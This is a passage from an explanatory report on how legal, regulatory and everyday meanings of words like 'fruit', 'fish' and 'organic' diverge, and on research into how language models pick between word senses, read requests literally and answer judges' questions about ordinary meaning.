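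California's Supreme Court declined to review the case in September 2022. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye wrote that this was neither an endorsement nor a rejection, and predicted that some people would still take it as a ruling that bees are fish. She pointed out that the US Supreme Court had recently held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a different statute. She also invited legislators to clarify the law.

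Both courts in this case gave "fish" a meaning that shoppers would not recognize, and differed only over how broad it was. The appeal judges declined to say whether section 45 applied elsewhere in the code, where the context might require a different answer. A definition can therefore apply in one chapter of a legal code but not in another, so an assistant that learned from this case that "legally, bees are fish" would be wrong.

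### Definitions for jam, organic food and natural food

Regulators can state in advance which meaning they intend. The European Union's jam directive, which counts carrots and rhubarb stalks as fruit, does so with the words "for the purposes of this Directive". Its full list mixes foods that the cook and the botanist classify in every possible way:

| Food the directive counts as fruit | Fruit in the kitchen | Fruit in botany |
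|---|---|---|
| Melon, watermelon | Yes | Yes |
| Tomato, cucumber, pumpkin | Usually not | Yes |
| Rhubarb stalks | Often | No |
| Carrot, sweet potato | No | No |

The directive sets recipes for products sold as jam, including a minimum amount of fruit. Without the clause, carrot jam would count as containing no fruit and could not meet that minimum. The list makes sense as a group of things that people boil with sugar, but not as a guide for shoppers looking for fruit.

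A 2024 amendment changed other parts of the directive. FSAI's *fruit jam jelly marmalade and chestnut puree*, a guide from Ireland's food safety regulator, describes a higher minimum fruit content and a change in the defined term from "marmalade" to "citrus marmalade". The new requirements apply from June 2026, according to the trade outlet FoodBev. An assistant that relies on the 2001 text to answer a jam maker could therefore get the recipe or the label wrong.

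The United States and the European Union both certify food as *organic*, but their production rules differ. The EU's current organic regulation, in force for producers since 2022, requires crops to grow in living soil, with narrow exceptions. The USDA lets certifiers approve hydroponic growers, who raise plants in water and nutrients. Hydroponic lettuce can therefore be certified organic in California but not in Spain. A grower who asks an assistant whether a crop is organic is using the farming sense of the word but still needs to say which country's rules apply.

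The US Food and Drug Administration has handled *natural* more loosely, through a policy rather than a formal regulation. It takes the word to mean that a food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people would not normally expect in it. Added coloring counts as artificial even if it comes from a plant. The policy does not address pesticides, or processes such as pasteurization and irradiation. In 2015 the agency asked the public whether it should write a formal definition.

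The agency's policy covers only part of what shoppers mean by "natural". It concerns what a maker has added, whereas the Americans in Rozin's studies cared about a food's whole history. Applying the phrase "normally expect" also requires everyday judgment. A food company asking whether it may print "natural" on a label needs the policy, but someone asking for natural snacks probably means something stricter or vaguer.

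### How ordinary people read legal words

The ordinary-meaning canon rests on the assumption that the public reads a law much as it reads anything else. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) tested that assumption in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, using five studies with 4,365 people. Participants paid close attention to the kind of text they were reading, and regularly took terms in a law to have technical legal meanings rather than everyday ones.

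The researchers conclude that a judge who wants to respect ordinary readers should often look beyond ordinary meaning, and they propose a presumption in favor of legal meaning. The finding makes the California ruling less strange from the public's perspective, since readers who see "fish" in a wildlife code may already suspect that it has a special definition. But few people would guess that the definition includes bees. The canon is therefore hard to defend as a source of fair notice, whether or not readers suspect a special definition.

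The studies concern technical *legal* meanings. They don't show that people read the words of a law in their scientific sense, so they aren't evidence that the tariff on tomatoes should have followed botany. For an assistant, they are a reason to treat a pasted contract or regulation differently from a chat message, and to look for a definition in the document first.

In their Columbia essay, the same three researchers tested whether people follow the canons that judges use. They gave short scenarios to 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students. In many responses, people limited general words to the things that seemed relevant, which the researchers call "intuitive anti-literalism". In the same way, a helper told to "put all the fruit in the fridge" doesn't go out to buy more.

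Judges sometimes read rules the same way. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Justice Holmes, that a stolen airplane was not a "vehicle" under a law that listed automobiles, trucks, wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle". Tobia and colleagues attribute the result to this list, which leads a reader to expect things that travel on land.

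The findings about technical meanings and anti-literalism are compatible. A reader can expect a law to define its terms in a special way and still refuse to apply a rule to cases unrelated to its purpose. An assistant needs both habits when a user asks it to apply a written rule.

### Dictionaries and usage data

When a statute doesn't define a word, judges who want more than their own sense of it usually consult a dictionary. Some now search a corpus, a large database of real texts, to see how writers use the word, and a few have consulted language models. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia compared dictionaries and corpora with people's own judgments across ten examples. Some participants judged directly what a word covered, while others worked from a dictionary definition or from usage data.

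Neither dictionary definitions nor usage data reliably matched what people said when they judged the word directly, and the two often disagreed. The definitions led to broad readings, and the usage data led to readings limited to typical cases. *Fruit* shows why this could happen. The definitions in *Nix v. Hedden* covered any part of a plant that holds the seed, which includes cucumbers and acorns. A newspaper search for the word would turn up mostly apples, oranges and bananas.

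Tobia also warns against what he calls the Nonappearance Fallacy, the assumption that a use missing from the database lies outside a word's ordinary meaning. Clark and Murphy's point about penguins is a reason to take this warning seriously. Writers may likewise seldom call an olive "a fruit" even if they would agree that it is one, in which case the missing use would not show that olives fall outside the ordinary meaning of *fruit*.

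Thomas Lee, then a justice on Utah's highest court, and the lawyer Stephen Mouritsen had promoted the use of corpora in court. In *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), they reply that Tobia took his survey answers as the true meaning without defending that choice. They argue that surveys give no special access to what speakers know about their language, that his questions left out the sentence and situation in which a word appears, and that his results about typical cases come from how he designed the corpus task. They also deny that their method always picks the most frequent sense.

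Their strongest objection is about context. A bare question about whether something is a vehicle has the same weakness as the card-sorting tasks, which gave participants no purpose for sorting. But this objection weakens Tobia's baseline more than his comparison. Even if the survey answers are not the true meaning, dictionaries and usage data still supported different answers, and a judge would need a reason to prefer one.

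Lee and Mouritsen accept that someone must choose between the language of legislators and that of the public before a corpus can help. They see it as a strength that a researcher can build a corpus for whichever community matters. An assistant must make the same choice about *organic*, because a corpus of chemistry papers and one of grocery advertisements would each point clearly to a different meaning.

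### Differences between a ruling and a reply

An assistant can look for a meaning in the same order as the judges. If a user supplies a document and asks whether it covers prawns, the assistant can first check for a definition in the document that applies to the passage in question, then for a special sense in the relevant trade or science, and otherwise use the everyday sense. If the answer is still in doubt, it can consider the purpose of the text, as the judges did with the protective aim of California's act in the bee case.

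An ordinary request, unlike a statute, has one author, who is usually still available to explain it. A court generally cannot ask a legislature what it meant. The New York court could question two of the people behind its oil law, but they gave different answers, because many people make a statute and they need not agree. A parent who wants fruit for a lunch box can say whether cherry tomatoes count.

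A ruling also binds people who took no part in writing the text, so judges have good reason to prefer a meaning that strangers could have foreseen, even over one that the author privately intended. That reason doesn't apply to the lunch-box list, because nobody but the parent relies on it. If this parent has always called cucumber a fruit, the assistant should include cucumber.

They apply again when the user is writing for other people. A caterer and the assistant helping to draft a "no fish" policy may both understand that prawns are allowed. The staff and guests who read the policy will not know that, and a guest with a shellfish allergy could be harmed by assuming that it rules out prawns. The policy should therefore say that prawns are allowed.

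## Tests of how language models choose between word meanings

A model can correctly describe what each sense of a word covers and still use the wrong one when answering a request. For example, it may be able to explain that eggplant is a fruit to botanists and a vegetable to cooks, yet still suggest eggplant when someone asks for fruit to pack in a lunch box.

Researchers have mostly tested models' knowledge of word meanings separately from their choice between those meanings. Some studies measure knowledge by comparing a model's categories with people's. Others come closer to measuring choice by putting a word in a contract or a medical note and checking which meaning the model uses. Benchmarks of implied meaning test a further ability, working out what a speaker left unsaid.

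### Everyday categories inside a model

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that appear in similar text tend to get similar numbers, so researchers can measure how close "robin" is to "bird". *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used these distances to compare more than 40 models with the ratings that Rosch, and later McCloskey and Glucksberg, collected from people in the 1970s. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

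The researchers first clustered each model's embeddings into as many groups as people had categories. They scored the overlap between the groups and the categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model beat chance, and the typical score was about 0.55 at the layer where the match was best. Model size made little difference, and BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

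The models did worse on typicality, or how good an example of its category something is. If the embeddings captured typicality, "apple" would lie closer to "fruit" than "olive" does. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings reached 0.38 for BERT but was below 0.15 for most models of the kind that now power assistants. The layers that separated categories best also tended to preserve typicality worst.

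Shani and colleagues then asked how efficiently a set of categories summarizes its items. Their measure adds two quantities, and a lower total means a more efficient summary. The first is the information the grouping carries, in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The second is spread, the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the center of its group.

Take eight foods, four of them fruits and four vegetables. Picking out one food from eight takes three yes-or-no questions. Someone who already knows that it is a fruit needs only two, so the grouping carries one bit:

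```
Information = log2(8) − [4 × log2(4) + 4 × log2(4)] / 8
            = 3 − 2
            = 1 bit
```

A good grouping keeps both the spread and the number of bits fairly low. A single group of eight would carry no information and have a wide spread, while eight groups of one would have no spread but require the full three bits.

The groups that the computer found in the models' embeddings had lower totals than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress heavily, while people keep less tidy categories that preserve more detail. Part of this result comes from the method. The sorting procedure looks for groups with a small spread, which is one of the two quantities added to get the total, and people's categories were not optimized in this way. The researchers also found no correlation between a model's total and its score on a test of general knowledge, so a model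 with a lower total is not necessarily a better or worse assistant.

This study tests what language models know about categories. It cannot test how they choose between word meanings, because the researchers found few words with several meanings when they checked their word list. They also needed access to the models' internal numbers, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

A model's answers can reflect typicality better than its embeddings suggest. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which researchers asked ChatGPT to rate typicality. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, about as well as human participants' ratings did. Weak typicality in a model's embeddings is therefore poor evidence that an assistant would offer olives before apples when asked for fruit.

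### Lists of examples in Italian

Pedrotti and colleagues tested how well models produce examples of a category, as they must when a user asks for ten fruits. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of everyday things, such as dogs or pasta, and collected 24,659 examples for 187 words. Eight models then did the same task, and their lists agreed poorly with people's, though the agreement varied by subject.

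Some of the models' examples did not seem to exist. The researchers counted an example as valid if it appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian text. For the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, 82 percent of examples were valid. Across all eight models, the share of valid examples was highest for food, at 85 percent, and lowest for plants, at 52 percent. The number of examples widely shared among people was also highest for food and lowest for plants.

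Llama often went wrong by extending a pattern. It produced a 13-armed candelabrum from a five-armed one. Italian has names for the red fir and the Douglas fir, and the model added a "red California fir". The researchers rejected this last example because the Italian phrase never appeared in their text collection, but the California red fir is a real tree. A phrase can be missing from a collection just because it is rare, as Tobia warned judges who search text collections, so the researchers may have overcounted the examples that the models invented. Even so, an assistant could choose the right sense of a word and still fail the user by making up items to fill the list.

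### Purpose, composition and appearance

Putnam argued that a thing's inner nature determines what it is. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues tested whether the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM classify things that way. Both models were superseded long ago, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In a typical story, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result still looks like a chicken, but it produces no eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. The model then has to classify the result as a chicken or a worm. The researchers varied what the thing looked like, what it was made of and what it did.

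- **Purpose against appearance.** Changing what the thing did made GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to use the new name. Changing its appearance added about 11 points.
- **Composition against appearance.** Changing what it was made of added about 46 points, compared with 26 for appearance.
- **All three together.** Purpose had the largest effect and appearance the smallest. The gap between purpose and composition was wide for artifacts and living things but only 7 points for things like lightning and soil.

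BLOOM gave weaker and more mixed results. The researchers conclude that language alone may be enough to pass on the belief that things have essences. A simpler possible explanation is that the wording of the stories may have given GPT-3 a strong hint. The stories said that the thing *only* did what the new kind does, in words GPT-3 had supplied when asked for each thing's purpose. GPT-3 also did not reliably match people's answers in general. When the researchers reran older experiments on an earlier version of GPT-3, its agreement with the majority of participants ranged from 7 to 91 percent.

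A model that gives so much weight to purpose might favor the cook's category of fruit, which depends on how people use a food. The experiments didn't test this, because none of the words in them had both an everyday and a technical sense.

### When a document's definition is missing

Suppose a contract defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit, and many pages later requires a distributor to report any unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Under that definition, the distributor does not have to report misuse of a similar name that is not on the list, but nothing in the reporting clause shows this.

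Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, built multiple-choice questions of this kind and asked them with and without the local definition. For the most controlled test, they invented a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and some were common words in their usual meaning. Without the definitions, two models made these errors on 456 questions:

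| Kind of term | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, redefined | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word, usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Rarity cannot explain this order, because the invented words are the rarest. A more likely reason is that redefined words have a familiar meaning that can mislead the model, and invented words don't.

The study tests which meaning a model falls back on when the information it needs is missing. The models' errors are errors only by the standard of the full document, and a person who had never seen the definition would probably make many of them too. The questions offered four answers and no chance to ask for the definition or decline to answer, so the study doesn't show what the models would do in a conversation.

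### Repeated answers and stated confidence

A model that hesitated whenever it lacked a definition could warn the user. Wu and Xiao looked for signs of hesitation in DeepSeek V4 Flash, which got 229 of 761 questions wrong on its first attempt. They asked each question ten more times, and on 93 of the 229 the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Taking the majority answer still left 142 wrong.

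The researchers then measured how well each signal separated wrong answers from right ones. They compared randomly chosen pairs of one wrong and one right answer to the questions on redefined words, where guessing would identify the wrong answer half the time. Disagreement among the ten answers was higher for the wrong answer in about 56 percent of pairs, and the model's stated confidence was lower for the wrong answer in about 46 percent.

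Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with each answer, did somewhat better. Across all three kinds of term, its score picked out the wrong answer 64 percent of the time without a definition and 82 percent when given a short explanation of the term. Wu and Xiao did not run these tests on GPT-6 Astra, which may give better warnings.

### How much a supplied definition helps

Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definitions raised its accuracy on the invented vocabulary from 70 to 97 percent. When the model wrote its own explanation of each term without seeing the source, it reached only 71 percent. These explanations fixed 86 errors but made 79 correct answers wrong. An assistant therefore gains little from writing out its own guess at what a term means in a given business.

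Models differ in how well they follow a definition once they have it. On 1,244 human-written questions that each gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning 99.8 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63 percent. For the stronger model, the main difficulty is getting the definition. Many systems show a model only a few passages from a long document, and in Wu and Xiao's trials with contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time.

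Errors on questions about real contracts were harder to fix. Adding the definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra from 79 to 84 percent correct on 1,500 questions. It fixed 163 of 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, so the definition alone may not be enough. The results also depend on how the researchers built the questions. On a separate set of 671 questions about defined terms, the original contract wording raised accuracy from 77 to 98 percent.

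The study's main weakness is its answer keys, which a model drafted from the sources. One researcher answered 27 questions from the sources without seeing the keys, then reviewed the disagreements. The sources supported 10 of the keys. Another 14 questions were invalid or lacked enough support in the sources, and three were borderline. One question had only the letters A to D as its options. The researchers chose many of these questions because two checking models had disagreed on them, so these numbers do not give the overall rate of bad keys.

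In a separate check, the two models reviewed 20 questions from each source. Both supported the answer key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions, 13 of the contract questions and 3 of the Reddit glossary questions. This suggests that the 36.5 percent figure for GPT-6 Astra is more reliable than the contract results. However, DeepSeek also missed 78 percent of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6 Astra missed. If the two models' errors were independent, the overlap would have been 29 percent. The familiar meanings may have misled both models, but errors in the answer key would also make both look wrong.

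### A general model and a medical model

A doctor who writes "tears" in a patient's notes may mean torn muscle. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested how two small models handle such terms: the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical, a version of the same model with extra training on medical text.

The first test gave the models a term in a medical note and asked them to choose its definition from five options. This mostly measures knowledge of the technical sense. The second test asked whether the term was jargon in that note, meaning a use that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. This is closer to choosing a sense from context.

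| Test | General model | Medical model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Decide whether the term is jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

The medical model did no better than the general model on definitions and did worse on context. The general model missed a technical use in 196 of the 197 terms that only it got wrong, while the medical model called an ordinary use technical in 367 of the 368 terms that only it got wrong.

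Keng and Sun also examined which parts of each model contributed to these answers. Largely the same parts carried the information in both models, but the medical model gave more weight to those that favored "jargon". When the researchers adjusted this weighting, the medical model performed as well as the general one. The extra training seems to have changed the model's default interpretation more than its knowledge. A hospital assistant built this way might mistake a patient's everyday words for clinical terms.

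Both models are small and scored only a little above guessing on the second test, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading models. Labeling a word as jargon is also easier to score than using it correctly in a reply. The comparison is still useful because the two models share the same original model and differ only in their later training.

### Senses that simple explanations leave out

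People often ask a model to explain a word simply, without saying where they saw it. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, tested five models on English words that have clearly different meanings, such as *bat*. They called an answer complete if it gave every main meaning, mentioned that the word had others, or asked about the context.

| Request | Complete answers, from the worst model to the best |
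|---|---|
| "What is the definition of" the word? | 69–84% |
| The same, "in simple language" | 22–44% |
| Explain it "like I am 5 years old" | 1–16% |

The models could have given more meanings than they did, because they listed several when the prompt did not ask for a simple answer. Simple answers were most likely to include the more common meanings. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of *organic* could similarly get the farming sense with no hint that chemists use the word differently.

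A reminder that some words have more than one meaning usually helped. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the five-year-old request by 51 percentage points, but lowered GPT-4o mini's score on the plain request by 17. Additional training on 116 pairs of better and worse answers also improved Llama 3.1 8B on words outside the training set.

The study sets a strict standard. It tests whether a model acknowledges a choice of meanings, not whether it makes the right choice. A child who has just seen a bat in the attic needs an explanation of the animal only, and a list of meanings would be a worse answer. But the requests gave no such context, so the models had no evidence for dropping the other meanings.

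### Judges who asked a model for ordinary meaning

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has asked language models about word meanings in two cases. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the question was whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". In *United States v. Deleon*, the defendant had threatened someone with a gun without touching them, and Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained".

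Newsom reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from a wide range of writing. In the second case he gave models a more modest role alongside dictionaries. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, object that learning patterns of use is different from being able to describe them on request. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, suspect that models answer such questions largely from what people have written *about* words, including dictionary definitions. If so, a judge who asks a model is partly consulting dictionaries, with the broad readings that Tobia found in them.

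Supporters of the method have tried to improve on asking a question only once. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each prompt 100 times, asking whether things such as a bicycle or a skateboard are vehicles. They argue that the spread of replies is better evidence than one "best" reply. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, builds on Newsom's suggestion that what many answers share may reveal the common core of a word's meaning.

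Wu and Xiao's results are less damaging to this idea than they may seem, because many of the wrong answers their models repeated were probably the ordinary reading, which is what the judge wants. The larger problem is that a model can consistently give one answer to one wording of a question and the opposite answer to another wording.

Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the part of each of the 2,835 people in Tobia's survey about vehicles, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. That is the best result for the supporters, but it covers only one word, and the survey was published in 2020, so it may have been in the model's training data. Kruse discusses that concern, but a test on new words with new survey answers would address it more convincingly.

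Critics doubt that the answers are stable or that they reflect what people think. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article, makes both objections. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) warn that lawyers and judges may rely on models inappropriately. They got opposite answers by subtly changing Newsom's questions.

### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama and colleagues tested this instability on a larger scale. They used 138 short stories about insurance claims from an earlier study, in which 1,338 American speakers of English had judged whether the claims were covered. In one story, a driver has insurance for "car accessories", and an accident damages the car's satellite navigation device. Whether the claim is covered depends on whether ordinary speakers would call the device an accessory.

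The researchers asked 15 models about each story in nine ways. Some changes were small, such as asking for "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". In other versions, the researchers asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or was *not* covered. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible first words of its reply.

The researchers tested 15 models on 138 stories, using nine phrasings of the question. Models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of model and story. On the plain yes-or-no question, three models each gave the same answer for every story. For Llama 70B, changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by more than 40 percentage points.

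Requiring all nine verdicts to match makes the models look more erratic than most users would find them. Asking whether someone *disagrees* that a person is *not* covered would confuse many people too. Without the four most troublesome phrasings, the remaining five verdicts all matched in 33 percent of cases. GPT-4, the steadiest model, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine phrasings for 68 of the 138 stories. A lawyer could still keep rewording a question until the model gave the desired answer.

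GPT-4 agreed with people moderately at best. Its answers to the plain question accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. Under the most favorable reading of its probabilities, GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83 percent of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. One large disagreement was over an artist's bathtub full of paint that cracked and leaked, where the question was whether this counted as a flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people thought the claim was covered.

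The prompts specified that the word was meant as ordinary speakers would understand it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model knows where an everyday category ends and still shows that knowledge after rewording, but not whether it can tell that a request calls for the everyday sense.

All 15 models, including GPT-2, are old by the standards of late 2026. Most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. The researchers chose them partly for that reason, since Newsom's argument depends on the amount of text that models learn from.

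Newer models are less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, was relatively robust to changes in wording but still did not match people's judgments well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos likewise report that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones but can still give implausible yes-or-no answers.

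People disagree about how accurate a model must be to help a judge. The legal scholar Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of questions from decided US cases, and argues that it tracks public opinion at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be wary of a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Martínez's comparison is fair if the judge would otherwise rely on intuition, but a judge who can afford a survey could ask the public directly.

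## Evidence that models read instructions too literally

A language model that lists okra when asked for fruit for a lunch box may lack the information that children rarely eat it raw. If the model has that information and lists okra anyway because botanists call it a fruit, it is reading the request too literally.

Caution can look much like reading an instruction too literally. If a user tells a shopping assistant to take the fruit out of an order, the assistant might remove the apples, leave the tomatoes and ask about them. It would be keeping to a narrow reading on purpose, because a wrong guess could remove tomatoes the user wanted.

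Two tests can separate these explanations, though few studies use both. Asking the model about okra in a separate conversation tests its knowledge, and letting it ask questions shows whether it detected any ambiguity in the instruction.

### Wrong answers that take words at face value

Someone who says "The kitchen is a bit warm" may want a window opened. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested whether eight models understand remarks like this in English and Mandarin Chinese. Their benchmark has 1,886 multiple-choice items on eight topics, including irony, humor, metaphor and indirect requests. Some items are short stories that researchers wrote as tests, and others come from existing dialogue, including lines from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*.

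On six of the topics, each wrong option is labeled by type of mistake. One option might be based on a literal reading of a remark, while another might repeat a word from the story but miss the point. Cao and colleagues counted these mistakes separately for each combination of model, language and source (stories or sitcom dialogue), 32 in all. Literal answers were the most common type of error in 31 of them. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash on Chinese dialogue, where it made only 18 errors.

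A model can make few literal errors even when most of its errors are literal. On the English stories, all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's errors were literal, but it made only six in 375 answers. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model, made 157 errors.

The researchers also gave the sitcom items to ten native speakers of each language. The table shows what share of wrong answers were literal.

| Topic | Models, English | People, English | Models, Chinese | People, Chinese |
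|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 38% | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Irony | 54% | 45% | 76% | 15% |
| Remarks that break one of Grice's maxims | 65% | 60% | 36% | 17% |

The models' errors were literal more often than people's in all six comparisons, but the human percentages are uncertain because people made few errors. For example, the 15 percent for Chinese irony is three answers out of 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than the native speakers on five of the six tasks, so the benchmark is better evidence of a literal bias in weaker models than of a serious problem in the strongest one.

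The models might have done better with full built-in reasoning, which the researchers turned off or minimized where a model had it. The literal label applies only where the right answer was non-literal, so these percentages don't measure how often a model reads too much into a plain remark.

A test of number words gives clearer evidence that a model can read words literally even when it has the relevant knowledge. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' stories, someone asks a man whether his new electric kettle was expensive, and he answers with a price. If he says "$10,000", most people take him to mean that it cost too much. The researchers asked three models how likely the kettle was to have cost various amounts, given what he said. The models' answers correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53 and tended toward the literal price.

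The same models' estimates of ordinary prices for kettles, watches and laptops correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. When the researchers put each model's estimates into a version of the Rational Speech Act model, the resulting predictions correlated with people's interpretations at above 0.9. Tuning two settings to the human data helped the fit, but the language models evidently had most of the information they needed and didn't use it when asked directly.

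People treat "$51" as a little more exact than "$50", but the models treated round numbers as more exact. Simple literalness does not explain this result, because a consistently literal reader would have taken both numbers exactly.

### Gaps that models fill too readily

An instruction can also leave out details. "Stack three red blocks, then build another stack beside it" doesn't give the color or height of the second stack, and most people would copy the first. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) used instructions like this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* to test whether models fill in missing details, and whether they stop doing so when the speaker makes it unwise.

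Each model built structures for two imaginary speakers. Pragmatic Pia left out a color or number only when the builder could work it out from the previous step. Literal Lisa left out the same amount of information, but in eight of her 12 incomplete instructions she wanted something other than what the previous step suggested. After each attempt the model saw the structure the speaker had intended, so it could learn which speaker to trust.

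In a second version, the model could ask one question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. Asking and then building correctly was therefore worth 5 points with either speaker. Copying the previous step earned 10 points with Pia but lost about 3.3 on average with Lisa:

```
Copying with Lisa = (4 × 10 − 8 × 10) / 12 = −3.3 points
```

A builder who had worked out the difference would ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia. None of the three models came close. The first two columns of figures below come from the version without questions, and the last two from the version with questions.

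| Model | Copied the previous step, Pia | Copied the previous step, Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 92% | 8.5 | 9.5 |

With Pia, all three models usually filled the gaps sensibly without being given examples or told how, which is the opposite of over-literal reading. With Lisa, Claude kept making the same inference despite repeated evidence that it was wrong, which is closer to reading too loosely.

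GPT-5.1 did distinguish between the speakers. When Bila and colleagues asked for confidence ratings on a four-point scale, its average for incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, yet it asked Lisa no questions. Gemini was cautious with both speakers and asked about almost everything, including instructions from Pia that it could safely have completed. In an earlier study with the same instructions, people who asked questions asked Lisa more often than Pia, although they never got a reply.

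The builder's choice is harder when several speakers each know only part of the answer. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had three models act as directors, each seeing one side of a target structure made of toy blocks. A fourth model, the builder, had to follow their messages. The researchers told some builders to take messages at face value and others to think about what each director meant, using questions based on Grice's maxims. The table shows how much more of the structure was complete after 20 turns than at the start, in percentage points. The builder was always GPT-4.1 mini, with a tool for checking possible moves.

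| Extra instruction to the builder | GPT-4.1 mini as directors | GPT-5.4 mini as directors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Take messages at face value | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Think about what the director meant | 8.7 | 8.4 |

When the directors were also GPT-4.1 mini, the builder did about as well with no extra instruction as when told to be literal. It did somewhat better when told to consider what the directors meant. VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that the builder behaved more like a literal listener by default. When the directors were the newer model, the advice made almost no difference, perhaps because their messages needed less interpretation.

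These effects are small. Only one of eight such comparisons reached even borderline statistical significance, and without the checking tool, advice to consider the directors' meaning did not help. The group's main difficulty was inaccurate messages from the directors, followed by irrelevant ones, rather than misreading. Reading a message more perceptively can't recover information that the director got wrong. A single builder that could see every side and had a list of legal moves finished more than 90 percent of the structure.

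### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the correct kind of reading differs between tests. The *PILAPS* items and the kettle story require a model to go beyond the words, while the Lisa example requires it not to. A model that always looked for a further meaning would do well on irony and badly with Lisa, and a strictly literal model would do the reverse. Neither score alone shows whether a model can tell which reading a situation calls for.

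The models differ too. Several of those in *PILAPS* are small, and the number-word models date from 2024, while the two-speaker task used leading models from late 2025. The studies also measure different things. "Most errors were literal" describes only a model's mistakes, while "the model filled the gap 98 percent of the time" describes all its answers to a type of instruction, so both could be true of the same model.

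The two-speaker result is the more worrying one for an assistant that handles requests about fruit. Leading models can fill in unstated details, but they are poor at adjusting how they do this for a particular person. For example, a model may suggest grapes and apples to a botany teacher who has already rejected them twice.

### Possible causes

Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose literal options because those options repeat words from the remark. If someone says "The kitchen is a bit warm", an option about the kitchen's temperature resembles the remark more than one about opening a window. Other researchers have found that shared words influence models' answers, but this benchmark didn't test whether they explain these errors. Rewriting the literal options in different words could test this. If models then made fewer errors, the multiple-choice format would be part of the problem,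 and the problem might be smaller in a conversation where the user offers no options.

A second possibility is that developers reward models for things that are easy to check. A program can check whether a list of foods has ten items, but not whether a child would eat them. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, point out that automatic checking works well for mathematics and code, whereas the right reading of a remark often depends on context, the speaker's goals and social expectations. This is a reason such training might neglect implied meaning, but it doesn't show that the training makes models more literal. To test that, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they received those rewards.

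The explanation is still plausible, because later training can change which meaning a model tends to use, as it did for Keng and Sun's medical model. But rewarding a model for following the speaker's intended meaning could also make it read less literally.

The third suggestion is that models learn pedantry from pedantic text. People seldom write that a grape is a fruit, but they often write that a tomato is "technically" one. A model could learn this correction without learning how rarely it matters to someone making lunch. But as Bila and colleagues note, models also learn from ordinary language, in which people constantly mean more than they say. Examples of each influence are not enough to show which is stronger.

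Researchers could test this explanation. The people polled in Manhattan had mostly learned the botanical fact about tomatoes but not about string beans. If popular corrections cause the problem, models should wrongly treat tomatoes as fruits more often than string beans or okra. If models default to technical definitions in general, they should make this mistake about equally often with all three.

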